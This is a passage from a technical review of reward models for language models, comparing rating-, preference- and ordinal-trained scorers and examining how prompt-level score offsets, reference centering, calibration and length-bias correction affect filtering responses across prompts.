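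The two kappas also measure different kinds of agreement. The kappa for preferences covers only how two responses to the same prompt compare, while the kappa for ratings also counts agreement that the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. An absolute scale depends on agreement across prompts. A kappa of 0.791 is encouraging, but agreement on each prompt's average rating would be a more direct measure.

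Cleaning did make the labels more useful for training. Putting back the pairs with a wide spread lowered the model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also using all the annotations, instead of the three most similar, lowered it to 92.3.

### When ratings and preferences disagree

Preferences mostly follow the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference for one response and its lead in helpfulness. The same annotators graded the responses just before stating their preferences, and most people would try to be consistent, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

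About 27 percent of the pairs had equal helpfulness ratings. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of these, or about 12 percent of all pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can separate responses that a five-point scale cannot. They also cite older survey research by McCarty and Shrum (2000), which found that people made finer distinctions when they had to rank items than when they rated each one.

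Some of that consistency may come from the instructions. The guidelines told annotators to mark one response as slightly better when the two were equally correct but one was clearer or better formatted, and to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Annotators who all apply the same tie-breaking rule will agree even when they see no difference in helpfulness.

The extra detail from comparisons helps in best-of-n, which has to pick one response even when all of them deserve a 3. A filter that keeps everything rated 3 or higher should keep two responses that both deserve a 3, whichever one annotators prefer, and the preference doesn't show whether both deserve a 3 or both deserve a 1. The finding is a good reason to collect preferences as well as ratings, but not to replace ratings with preferences when the scores will be used for filtering.

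Another experiment supports collecting preferences directly when the goal is to rank responses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. Before this training, the model won 38.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that adjusts for response length. Training on the preferences that annotators gave directly raised its win rate to 40.4 percent, while training on preferences derived from the ratings lowered it to 32.6 percent.

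The grades may not be fully absolute, because annotators saw both responses before grading either. They preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. They also gave the second response a higher helpfulness grade in 39.3 percent of pairs and the first in 33.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured the response they read last.

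If annotators grade partly by comparison, they could give a decent response a lower grade beside an excellent one than they would give it alone. A rating-trained model would then learn scores that depend partly on which responses appeared together. Asking annotators to grade some responses in isolation would show how large the effect is.

### Ordinal labels from real conversations

Squared-error training treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which raters may not intend. Preference training doesn't make this assumption, but it also doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores. Ordinal training is a compromise that treats the labels as ordered grades without assuming equal steps between them.

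Peng and colleagues trained an ordinal reward model, WildReward, on signs of satisfaction in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to infer, from each user's next message, how the user felt about the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

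To find more positive examples, the researchers counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because a similar message nearby in the same conversation was positive, then discarded the remaining neutral cases. The final dataset has 186,000 responses graded from 1 (the user rejects the response) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied).

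For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss penalizes each of these three yes-or-no predictions separately. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Because the loss compares each response with its own grade, moving all the scores for a prompt up or down changes the loss, as with squared error. Giving the three probabilities equal weight in the final score reintroduces the assumption of equal steps between grades.

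User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality, and its errors can depend on the prompt. For example, users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4 percent of test pairs, but without them it did so in only 28.5 percent. The uncorrected labels made the model score refusals too low in general, so its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful response should win, was higher without the corrections (97.0 percent) than with them (72.0 percent).

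WildReward's accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt is mixed. Its larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, while the preference-trained Skywork model of the same size scored 93.1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher even when the worse one has a more attractive style, this version scored 69.7, while the best of eight other reward models scored 62.8.

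Peng and colleagues also ran a test that prompt offsets do affect. They took 948 responses from held-out conversations, each labelled as satisfying or disappointing the user, and measured how often a randomly chosen satisfying response scored higher than a randomly chosen disappointing one. The two responses usually come from different conversations, so a reward model with arbitrary offsets should do badly. WildReward did clearly better than the preference-trained reward models in the comparison.

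This result is relevant to filtering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the other reward models were trained on different data. The test labels also came from nearly the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, although two of the researchers removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste. A reward model can also do well on this test without judging quality. For example, if people asking for code complain more often than people asking for stories, a model would do better by giving every coding response a lower score. Unlike the other models, WildReward could have learned such patterns from its training data.

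Peng and colleagues also report good calibration, but they measured it on score gaps rather than absolute scores. They converted the gap between two responses' scores into a probability that the higher-scoring response was better. On average, this probability differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a reward model called ArmoRM. An offset shared by both scores cancels in the gap, so this measure cannot detect it. The comparison also does not test ordinal training against preference training, because Wang and colleagues and Ahrabian and colleagues both class ArmoRM as a regression model.

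### Adding quality labels to comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) begins with comparisons and then adds coarse grades. Its reward model assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9, using a language model's next-word probabilities for those digits. The score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities. Training maximizes the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other.

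Scoring responses from 1 to 9 does not by itself fix the absolute level of the scores. Suppose the preferred response has a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and the other has an equal chance of a 6 or a 4. The 7 beats both alternatives and the 5 beats only the 4, so the preferred response wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If every grade rises by 2, the probability is still 0.8. Only the ends of the scale limit such shifts, but they can also distort the scores, because the preference loss pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the other towards 1, even if both are excellent.

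The quality labels address this. Annotators, or an AI system, mark each response as good (grades 7 to 9), normal (4 to 6) or bad (1 to 3). In the simplest version, training counts only the probability that falls inside the labelled ranges. Suppose the preferred response in the example is labelled good and the other normal. Only the 7 counts for the preferred response, while both the 6 and the 4 count for the other, so the counted probability is 0.6. After the upward shift, both of the preferred response's grades count but only one of the other's does, and the counted probability falls to 0.5. The shift now makes the loss worse, so the labels determine an absolute level for the grades.

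When the two labels differ, the simplest version does not push a response's score up or down within its range. A refinement called region flooding widens the counted area so that training still pushes preferred responses' scores up and the others' down. Training can also mix labelled pairs with ordinary preference pairs, so a developer does not have to grade everything.

To test whether the ordinal form helps without quality labels, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter language model with the ordinal loss and with the Bradley-Terry loss. The Bradley-Terry version did 1.1 to 2.1 points worse across their benchmarks. Adding quality labels had mixed effects on accuracy within prompts. RewardBench accuracy fell from 91.3 to 88.9, while accuracy on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers rose from 66.1 to 67.3. The researchers suspect that their labels for general prompts, which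 an AI system had produced with only simple manual correction, were too noisy. In a role-playing task with more careful human labels, adding the labels raised a smaller model's accuracy from 74.4 to 75.8 percent.

The quality labels had a clearer effect on the level of the scores. The researchers sorted RewardBench responses by score into bad, normal and good, and compared these groups with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers had verified. Accuracy rose from 81.0 to 90.9 percent when training included quality labels, and the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

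In a smaller check, experts selected 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly poor ones. The reward model trained without quality labels scored most of the good responses above 5 and most of the poor ones below 5. Adding the labels to training moved the scores towards the ends of the scale, to between 7 and 9 for the good responses and between 1 and 3 for the poor ones.

The result without quality labels shows that a reward model can learn a useful absolute score level from comparisons that do not require one. Some of that level may come from what the language model had already learned about the meaning of scores such as 2 or 8, which a Bradley-Terry model with a new scoring head would lack. The 200 responses were also easy cases, chosen because they were clearly good or clearly poor, whereas a filter is most likely to err on responses in between.

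## Selecting responses across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise, a protocol that tests pooled selection directly. It takes a pool of responses, a reward model's scores for them, and an outside measure of quality such as human ratings. It then keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of responses and reports their average quality. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

The main pool, from HelpSteer, has 378 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent leaves 454 of its 1,512 responses. Two other pools cover different tasks. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and a summary's quality is the share of a reference summary's facts that it contains. IFEval has 541 prompts with six responses each. Its prompts give explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and a program checks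 whether each response follows them.

### Raw scores on a mixed pool

The researchers tested six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three preference-trained and three rating-trained. On HelpSteer, random selection gives an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings gives 3.73. Selecting by raw reward scores gave averages of 3.20 to 3.27 for the preference-trained models and 3.28 to 3.33 for the rating-trained ones, or 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement over random selection. No reward model could reach 3.73 in practice, because that would require predicting one annotator's ratings exactly, including the errors.

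The difference between the two kinds of model is weak evidence that ratings produce better scores for selection, because it is small and two of the rating-trained models, ArmoRM and DPA, had trained on HelpSteer ratings. The results do show that preference-trained scores can be useful for pooled selection, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine their absolute level.

Other kinds of scorer did about as well. WildReward, the ordinal model that learned from signs of user satisfaction, selected a set averaging 3.24. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also asked two proprietary language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate each response ten times, and used the mean rating as the score. The sets selected this way averaged 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku.

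Selection by a reward model with arbitrary score levels would still tend to keep the better responses to each prompt, so beating random selection doesn't prove that the level of the scores helps.

### Removing each prompt's level

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the level contributes by removing it. Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six responses to every prompt. Each reward model scored these twelve reference responses, and the researchers subtracted the mean from its scores for the HelpSteer responses to the same prompt. If a response scores 2.0 and the references average 1.5, its centered score is 0.5. This procedure, called reference centering, preserves the order of each prompt's responses and the score gaps between them.

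If the levels were arbitrary, centering should have improved the selection. It made the selection worse for all six models.

| Reward model | Training labels | Average rating, raw | Average rating, centered | Share of the selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 3.274 | 2.941 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
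| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Preferences | 3.240 | 2.976 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Preferences | 3.203 | 3.055 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.331 | 3.203 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.280 | 3.130 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.313 | 3.247 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The change in average rating equals the share of the selection replaced multiplied by the difference in average rating between the added and dropped responses. In the first row, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. All six losses are statistically distinguishable from zero, and they appear at every share of the pool the protocol keeps, from 10 to 70 percent.

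Centering shifted the selection away from prompts with good responses. Of the 454 responses kept, 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts whose responses were rated highest, and 28 to 91 more came from the third whose responses were rated lowest, depending on the model.

The number of responses kept from each prompt also accounts for most of the remaining room for improvement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best set that each model could have selected by keeping more responses from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing its ranking of any prompt's responses. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points to the raw selections. Correcting every ranking error would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. Both gains partly reflect noise, because the calculation uses the annotators' ratings to find the best set, but the difference between them is large.

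Centering removed roughly 40 to 75 percent of the improvement over random selection for preference-trained models, and roughly 15 to 35 percent for rating-trained models. This may be because pooled selection depends on the gaps between scores once centering removes their level. A rating-trained model's gaps are measured in grades, which should mean much the same for every prompt. A preference-trained model's gaps reflect how consistently judges prefer one response to another, which may vary more between prompts.

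Noise from measuring each prompt's level with twelve references is unlikely to explain much of the harm from centering. The researchers estimate that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the reference means came from real differences between prompts, and adding six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, barely changed the losses.

The choice of language model for the references matters more. The losses were 0.11 to 0.36 points with only the six Qwen references and 0.02 to 0.26 with only the six Phi references. A reference mean combines the reward model's offset with how well a particular language model answers the prompt, so no set of references isolates the offset. If a prompt is hard, the references score low because they are poor answers, and subtracting their mean hides that the HelpSteer responses are probably poor too.

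Removing part of the level did not help either. The researchers used half the prompts to choose what fraction of the reference mean to subtract, then tested that fraction on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1. They also fitted a regression with separate weights for the level and the centered score, which changed the average rating by −0.01 to +0.02 compared with raw scores.

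A predictor that used only prompt-level information, meaning which prompts tended to get good responses, selected sets averaging 3.02 to 3.15. For the two Skywork models, this beat selecting by the centered score, which measures how far a response stood above the references.

Centering mostly hurt selection in the other pools too. On IFEval, it lowered the share of kept responses that followed their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. On RoSE, it lowered the quality of the selected summaries for five of the six models, although one of those losses could easily be chance, and ArmoRM's result hardly changed. On HelpSteer, WildReward and the two Claude judges selected responses rated 0.10 to 0.22 points lower after centering. *Poolwise* is a recent preprint and its main pool is small, but the losses appeared across so many scorers that chance is an unlikely explanation.

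### Training with correct, shuffled and missing levels

Centering shows that the level of existing scores contains useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training can make that level more informative, using three versions of the same reward model. The first was trained on the full squared error, including the part that pulls each prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. The second was trained with mean ratings shuffled between prompts, so that each prompt's mean score was pulled towards another prompt's mean rating. The third was trained on only the within-prompt part of the error.

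The training data were 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. The researchers trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters from five random starts and tested them on 1,123 other HelpSteer prompts.

| Size | Mean ratings in training | Average rating of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
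| 1.7B | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Random selection from this pool gives 2.85. The larger model therefore beat random selection by 0.50 points when trained on the correct means, about a third more than the 0.38 points it gained without means. At both sizes, the version trained on the correct means gave the best results from every random start. The version without means had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen a worse model for pooled selection.

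Part of the gain may come from learning how HelpSteer's annotators grade, since the training and test ratings share a source. In a second experiment that partly addresses this, the researchers trained the same three versions on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer's 378 validation prompts. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the kept responses averaged 3.22 with correct means, 3.14 with shuffled means and 3.16 with none. Responses kept by a Bradley-Terry model trained on the preferences for the same pairs averaged 3.04.

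A within-prompt test can miss much of the difference between two reward models, as the comparison with the Bradley-Terry model shows. When each model picked the best of four responses to every prompt, the correct-mean model's picks rated only 0.02 points higher, a difference that could be chance. In pooled selection, its picks rated 0.18 points higher. The two models also differed in their labels and training settings, so the Bradley-Terry model's missing level may not account for the whole 0.18-point difference.

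The level was informative even when the loss did not depend on it. The researchers later retrained the versions with shuffled means and no means, and centered their scores. Centering lowered the average rating by 0.16 points for the version without means, but by only 0.07 for the shuffled version. This is probably because shuffled means train the model to give every prompt the same level, since one prompt's mean carries no information about another and the best guess is the overall mean. When there is no target for the level, it depends on what the network carries over from ranking responses within prompts.

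The correct means seem to have improved more than the level of the scores. In the retrained set, the correct-mean model led the version without means by 0.04 points on raw scores and by 0.06 after centering, so its lead must have come from better ranking or spacing within prompts. Centering reduced its lead over the shuffled version from 0.10 to 0.03. All the control versions reused the correct-mean model's training settings, which may have favoured that model. The researchers retrained two versions because they had lost the original weights. The new versions ordered pairs the same way as the originals only 81 to 85 percent of the time, but the overall result held.

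### Good overall agreement, poor choices within prompts

A scorer can also agree well with a quality measure overall and still choose badly among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores included in the data. With each prompt's mean subtracted from both, the correlation was 0.27.

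The grades were a weak guide for choosing the best of four responses. Selecting by grade found the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random choice. Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that a judge achieves. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the grades and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement about prompts therefore contributed about 0.41 to the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about responses to the same prompt only about 0.06. A judge that ranked each prompt's responses at random could still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

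Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both responses to a prompt the same grade in about 67 percent of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties became rare, and recovery in best-of-two rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent on the same pairs. Some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates both figures. In a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for the extra comparisons, direct comparison did worse than grading each response separately.

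Results varied among four other judges and a newer version, GPT-5.2, on a smaller sample of 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 did best, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B did worst, with 0.23 and 18.6 percent. For every judge tested, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation.

Landesberg calibrated each judge by fitting an increasing function from its grades to the reference scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left within-prompt recovery almost unchanged, because an increasing function cannot reverse the order of two responses.

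Landesberg did not test pooled selection, so it is unclear how well these judges would filter a dataset. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality. The decomposition is still a good reason to report agreement between prompts and within prompts separately, since a single correlation across the whole pool does not show which of the two a judge is good at.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts

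Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the same kind of variance share for reward models. The share runs from 0, when responses to the same prompt score no more alike than responses to different prompts, to 1, when all responses to a prompt get the same score. On HelpSteer, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for the 18 released scorers in this comparison and 0.26 for human helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six main reward models and about zero for human ratings.

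These gaps suggest that reward scores vary more with the prompt than they should, but the human ratings are an imperfect standard. Noise in the ratings makes responses to the same prompt look less alike, which lowers the share of variation due to the prompt. Correcting for this noise raises the human share on HelpSteer to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the annotators to be.

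In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness rating of one response to a prompt barely helps predict the rating of the other. This may be because annotators graded partly by comparing the two responses, which would have removed differences between prompts from the ratings. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and in the source of their responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these causes.

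A more direct test is whether a prompt's average score predicts how people rate other responses to it. The researchers split each prompt's responses in half and correlated the model's average score on one half with the average human rating on the other. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close to the correlation the ratings allow.

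The result did not hold for Reddit posts with several replies each, where votes measured quality. The correlation there was 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 between the votes on the two halves. A low correlation is unsurprising, because votes depend partly on how many people see a post, which a reward model has no information about. Even so, a level that is useful for one measure of quality may not be useful for another.

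To test why average scores differ between prompts, the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. Scores still clustered by original prompt, because responses to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a length. But the correlation between average scores and average ratings on HelpSteer fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models therefore need the original prompts to produce useful average scores, even though the averages differ without them.

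The variance share does not measure how well a reward model selects responses. Exponentiating all the scores can change the share without changing which responses are selected, and prompt offsets can raise the share even if they don't match real differences in quality.

### Predicting a prompt's level

Although training leaves the level open, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that a simple model can predict much of its variation across prompts from the prompt alone. They had five language models write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts for chat, coding, mathematics and instruction following, and scored the responses with three Bradley-Terry reward models.

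For each language model and reward model, the researchers fitted a linear regression on half the prompts. It predicted the average score of a prompt's 32 responses from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then used the other half to measure R², the share of the variation in average scores that the regression explained.

| Reward model | R² across all prompts |
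|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 |

Part of this reflects differences between the four kinds of prompt. Within a single kind, R² was often lower, and for InternLM-RM on instruction following it ranged from −0.14 to 0.06. A negative value means the regression did worse than predicting the same average for every prompt.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the levels are predictable, though they describe both as speculation. Training data contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a reward model towards a single scale that works for all the prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose most of their comparisons whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

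The result rules out levels that are mostly random noise, but it doesn't show that they track quality. If a reward model added a point for every ten words in the prompt, a regression could predict that offset perfectly, but the offset would still make a pooled selection favor responses to longer prompts.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested the predictions in routing, sending each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for cost. This routing does not need a level, because it compares language models on the same prompt.

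### Choosing a reward model for pooled selection

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy within prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether choosing by pooled selection works better. They compared nine scorers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts, picked the best by each measure, and checked the picks on the other half. Choosing by pooled selection gave an average rating 0.04 points higher.

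This is thin evidence because the whole advantage came from one half, where one measure picked ArmoRM and the other picked DPA. Both measures picked ArmoRM on the other half. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers removed 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Within-prompt accuracy excludes such prompts because they contain no better or worse response, but a filter must still keep or reject their responses.

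*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, tests part of what a filter needs with a set called Ties, which has 102 prompts with many correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above brown. The Ties score reflects both whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

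Suppose red scores 3.0, green 2.5 and brown 1.0. The gap between green and brown is 1.5, which is larger than the 0.5 spread between red and green, so the model passes both tests. If green scored 1.5 instead, the order would still be right, but the gap would be 0.5, smaller than the spread of 1.5. A filter with a cut-off of 2.0 would then keep red and drop green, although both are correct.

Ties therefore measures the spacing between scores, which matters for filtering and which ordinary accuracy misses. It does not measure offsets, because they leave the gap and the spread unchanged. The rest of the benchmark does not measure offsets either, because it tests whether a model picks the one correct response out of four.

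Reward models vary widely on Ties, with scores from about 60 to 88 among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. Across 14 reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that those with higher Ties scores tended to have a smaller share of their reward variance between prompts, with a correlation of −0.61. The uncertainty is large and many of the models are closely related, so the result justifies studying the connection further but not using Ties in place of a pooled test.

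### Moving a threshold to another dataset

The threshold described earlier, which kept 30 percent of one half of HelpSteer, kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 for five of the six main reward models. For the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, it kept 32 to 33 percent.

The average rating of the kept responses changed much less, from 3.17–3.38 on the half of HelpSteer used to set the threshold to 3.19–3.39 on HelpSteer2. But the share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1 percent to 3.4–8.5 percent. A developer who applies a threshold to new data could therefore get about the same average quality while keeping far more responses than planned, including more bad ones. This assumes that a rating of 3 means the same in both datasets, which is uncertain.

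### Training on the selected responses

A higher average rating does not guarantee better training data. A pooled rule can raise the average by favouring easy prompts, from which a language model may learn little. On IFEval, for instance, all six responses followed the instructions for 218 of the 541 prompts, so a filter could do well just by picking responses to these prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of whether the choice of filter affects the trained model. They filtered a training pool once by raw scores and once by centered scores. The two selections shared only 30 percent of their combined responses. They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on preference pairs from each selection and used other language models to judge the results.

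The judges preferred neither model, but the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Both fine-tuned models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had no measurable effect with either filter. The judges were also unreliable. When the two answers were swapped, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent.

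## Correcting scores after training

A developer can transform the scores of a finished reward model instead of retraining it. The errors this can fix depend on the information the transformation uses.

| Correction | Order within a prompt | Order across prompts | Prompt offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One increasing function of the score | Same | Same | Remains |
| Subtracting the average score of responses of similar length | Can change | Can change | Goes only so far as length predicts it |
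| Subtracting a reference score for the prompt | Same | Can change | Removed |
| Replacing the score with its rank among reference responses to the prompt | Same | Can change | Removed |

Some of these methods can also create ties. The papers that introduce these methods often call them "calibration", but only some compare scores with an outside quantity.

### One function for every score

Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with the formula p = σ(a·s + b). The developer labels some responses as acceptable or unacceptable and chooses a and b to make those labels as probable as possible. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the labels, without assuming a formula. The result is a step function.

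In the earlier example, where all of B's scores are 3 points higher, reviewers might accept A's best two responses but only B's best one.

| Response | Score | Acceptable | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Score with B's offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 2.0 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| A, second | 1.0 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| A, third | 0.0 | No | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
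| B, first | 4.5 | Yes | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| B, second | 3.5 | No | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| B, third | 2.5 | No | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.5 |

Isotonic regression is perfectly calibrated on these six responses, since two of the four with a probability of 0.50 are acceptable. But those two answer A and have lower scores than the two unacceptable ones, which answer B, so no increasing function of the score can rank the four correctly. Platt scaling with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep all of B's responses and none of A's. After B's offset is removed, any threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 keeps exactly the three acceptable responses.

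A single function is still useful when a developer needs probabilities, because preference-trained scores are not probabilities. The sigmoid of a single Bradley-Terry score is the chance of beating a response that scores 0, and training does not determine how good such a response is. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid directly to the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to answers whose correctness was known. This method predicted that 90 percent of the answers were correct, but only 47 percent were.

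Fitting the scores to 100 labelled answers reduced the expected calibration error from 0.455 to 0.073. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, measured across groups of answers with similar predictions. The fit could not improve the ranking, in which a random correct answer scored above a random incorrect one 71 percent of the time. A low calibration error doesn't make a score informative, because predicting 47 percent for every answer, which is about the overall share of correct answers, would bring the error close to zero.

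### Correcting for the length of the response

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct scores for a measurable feature of the response, mainly its length. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length: r = r* + b(length).
2. Assume that long and short responses are equally good on average, and that the bias changes slowly with length. Differences between the average scores at different lengths then come from the bias alone.
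3. Estimate the bias for each response by averaging the scores of responses with a similar length.
4. Subtract this average from the response's score.

Suppose a 1,200-character response scores 2.0 and a 400-character response to the same prompt scores 1.5. If responses of about those lengths average 1.6 and 0.8, subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.4 and 0.7, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

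The simple average depends on how wide a range of lengths counts as similar. A narrow range may contain too few responses, while a wide one may hide how the bias changes with length. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses closer to that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Neither method needs labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

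Across 33 preference-trained reward models, the regression raised RewardBench scores by about 2.9 points on average. Five models got worse, by about a point at most. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before the regression raised the average gain to 3.1 points.

Part of this gain comes from RewardBench itself, where the shorter response is the correct choice in 60 percent of all pairs and about 90 percent of those in Chat-Hard. The correction also helped in other tests. When eight reward models ranked 184 language models, the corrected rankings generally agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

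Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization. In four combinations of language model and reward model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 7 to 10 points higher than with uncorrected scores. The trained models' responses were 15 to 24 percent shorter.

#### When length is related to quality

The correction removes every relationship between score and length, including any that reflects quality. Longer responses may deserve higher scores when prompts ask for detailed explanations. If prompts ask for the shortest possible answers, the true reward should fall as length increases, so scores unrelated to length would still favour long responses too much.

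Huang and colleagues let the developer multiply the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. A constant of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, 1 removes the relationship with length, and a value above 1 makes the scores favour shorter responses. On RewardBench the best value was 1.4, which makes sense because the shorter response there is usually right. To choose the constant for another dataset, the developer needs to know how length and quality are related in it, and cannot learn this from the scores alone.

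#### Length and prompt offsets

This correction can remove part of a prompt offset. If a reward model gives essays high scores just because they are long, comparing them with other long responses lowers the essays' scores. But if the responses to A and B are all the same length, the method subtracts the same amount from all six scores and B's offset remains.

Per-prompt offsets can also distort the estimate of length bias. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every response to a tax question, and these responses are usually long. Long responses will then have a higher average score even if length has no effect within any prompt. The correction would treat the difference as length bias and penalize the longer of two responses to the same question. Subtracting each prompt's mean score and mean length before estimating the bias would avoid this, but the estimate would cover only length effects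 within prompts.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is unclear whether it improves pooled selection.

### Subtracting a reference score and limiting the reward

Reference centering made pooled selection worse because it also removes real differences in quality between prompts. In reinforcement learning, a reference score can instead mark the point beyond which further improvement matters less.

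Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to prompt x. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), so u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

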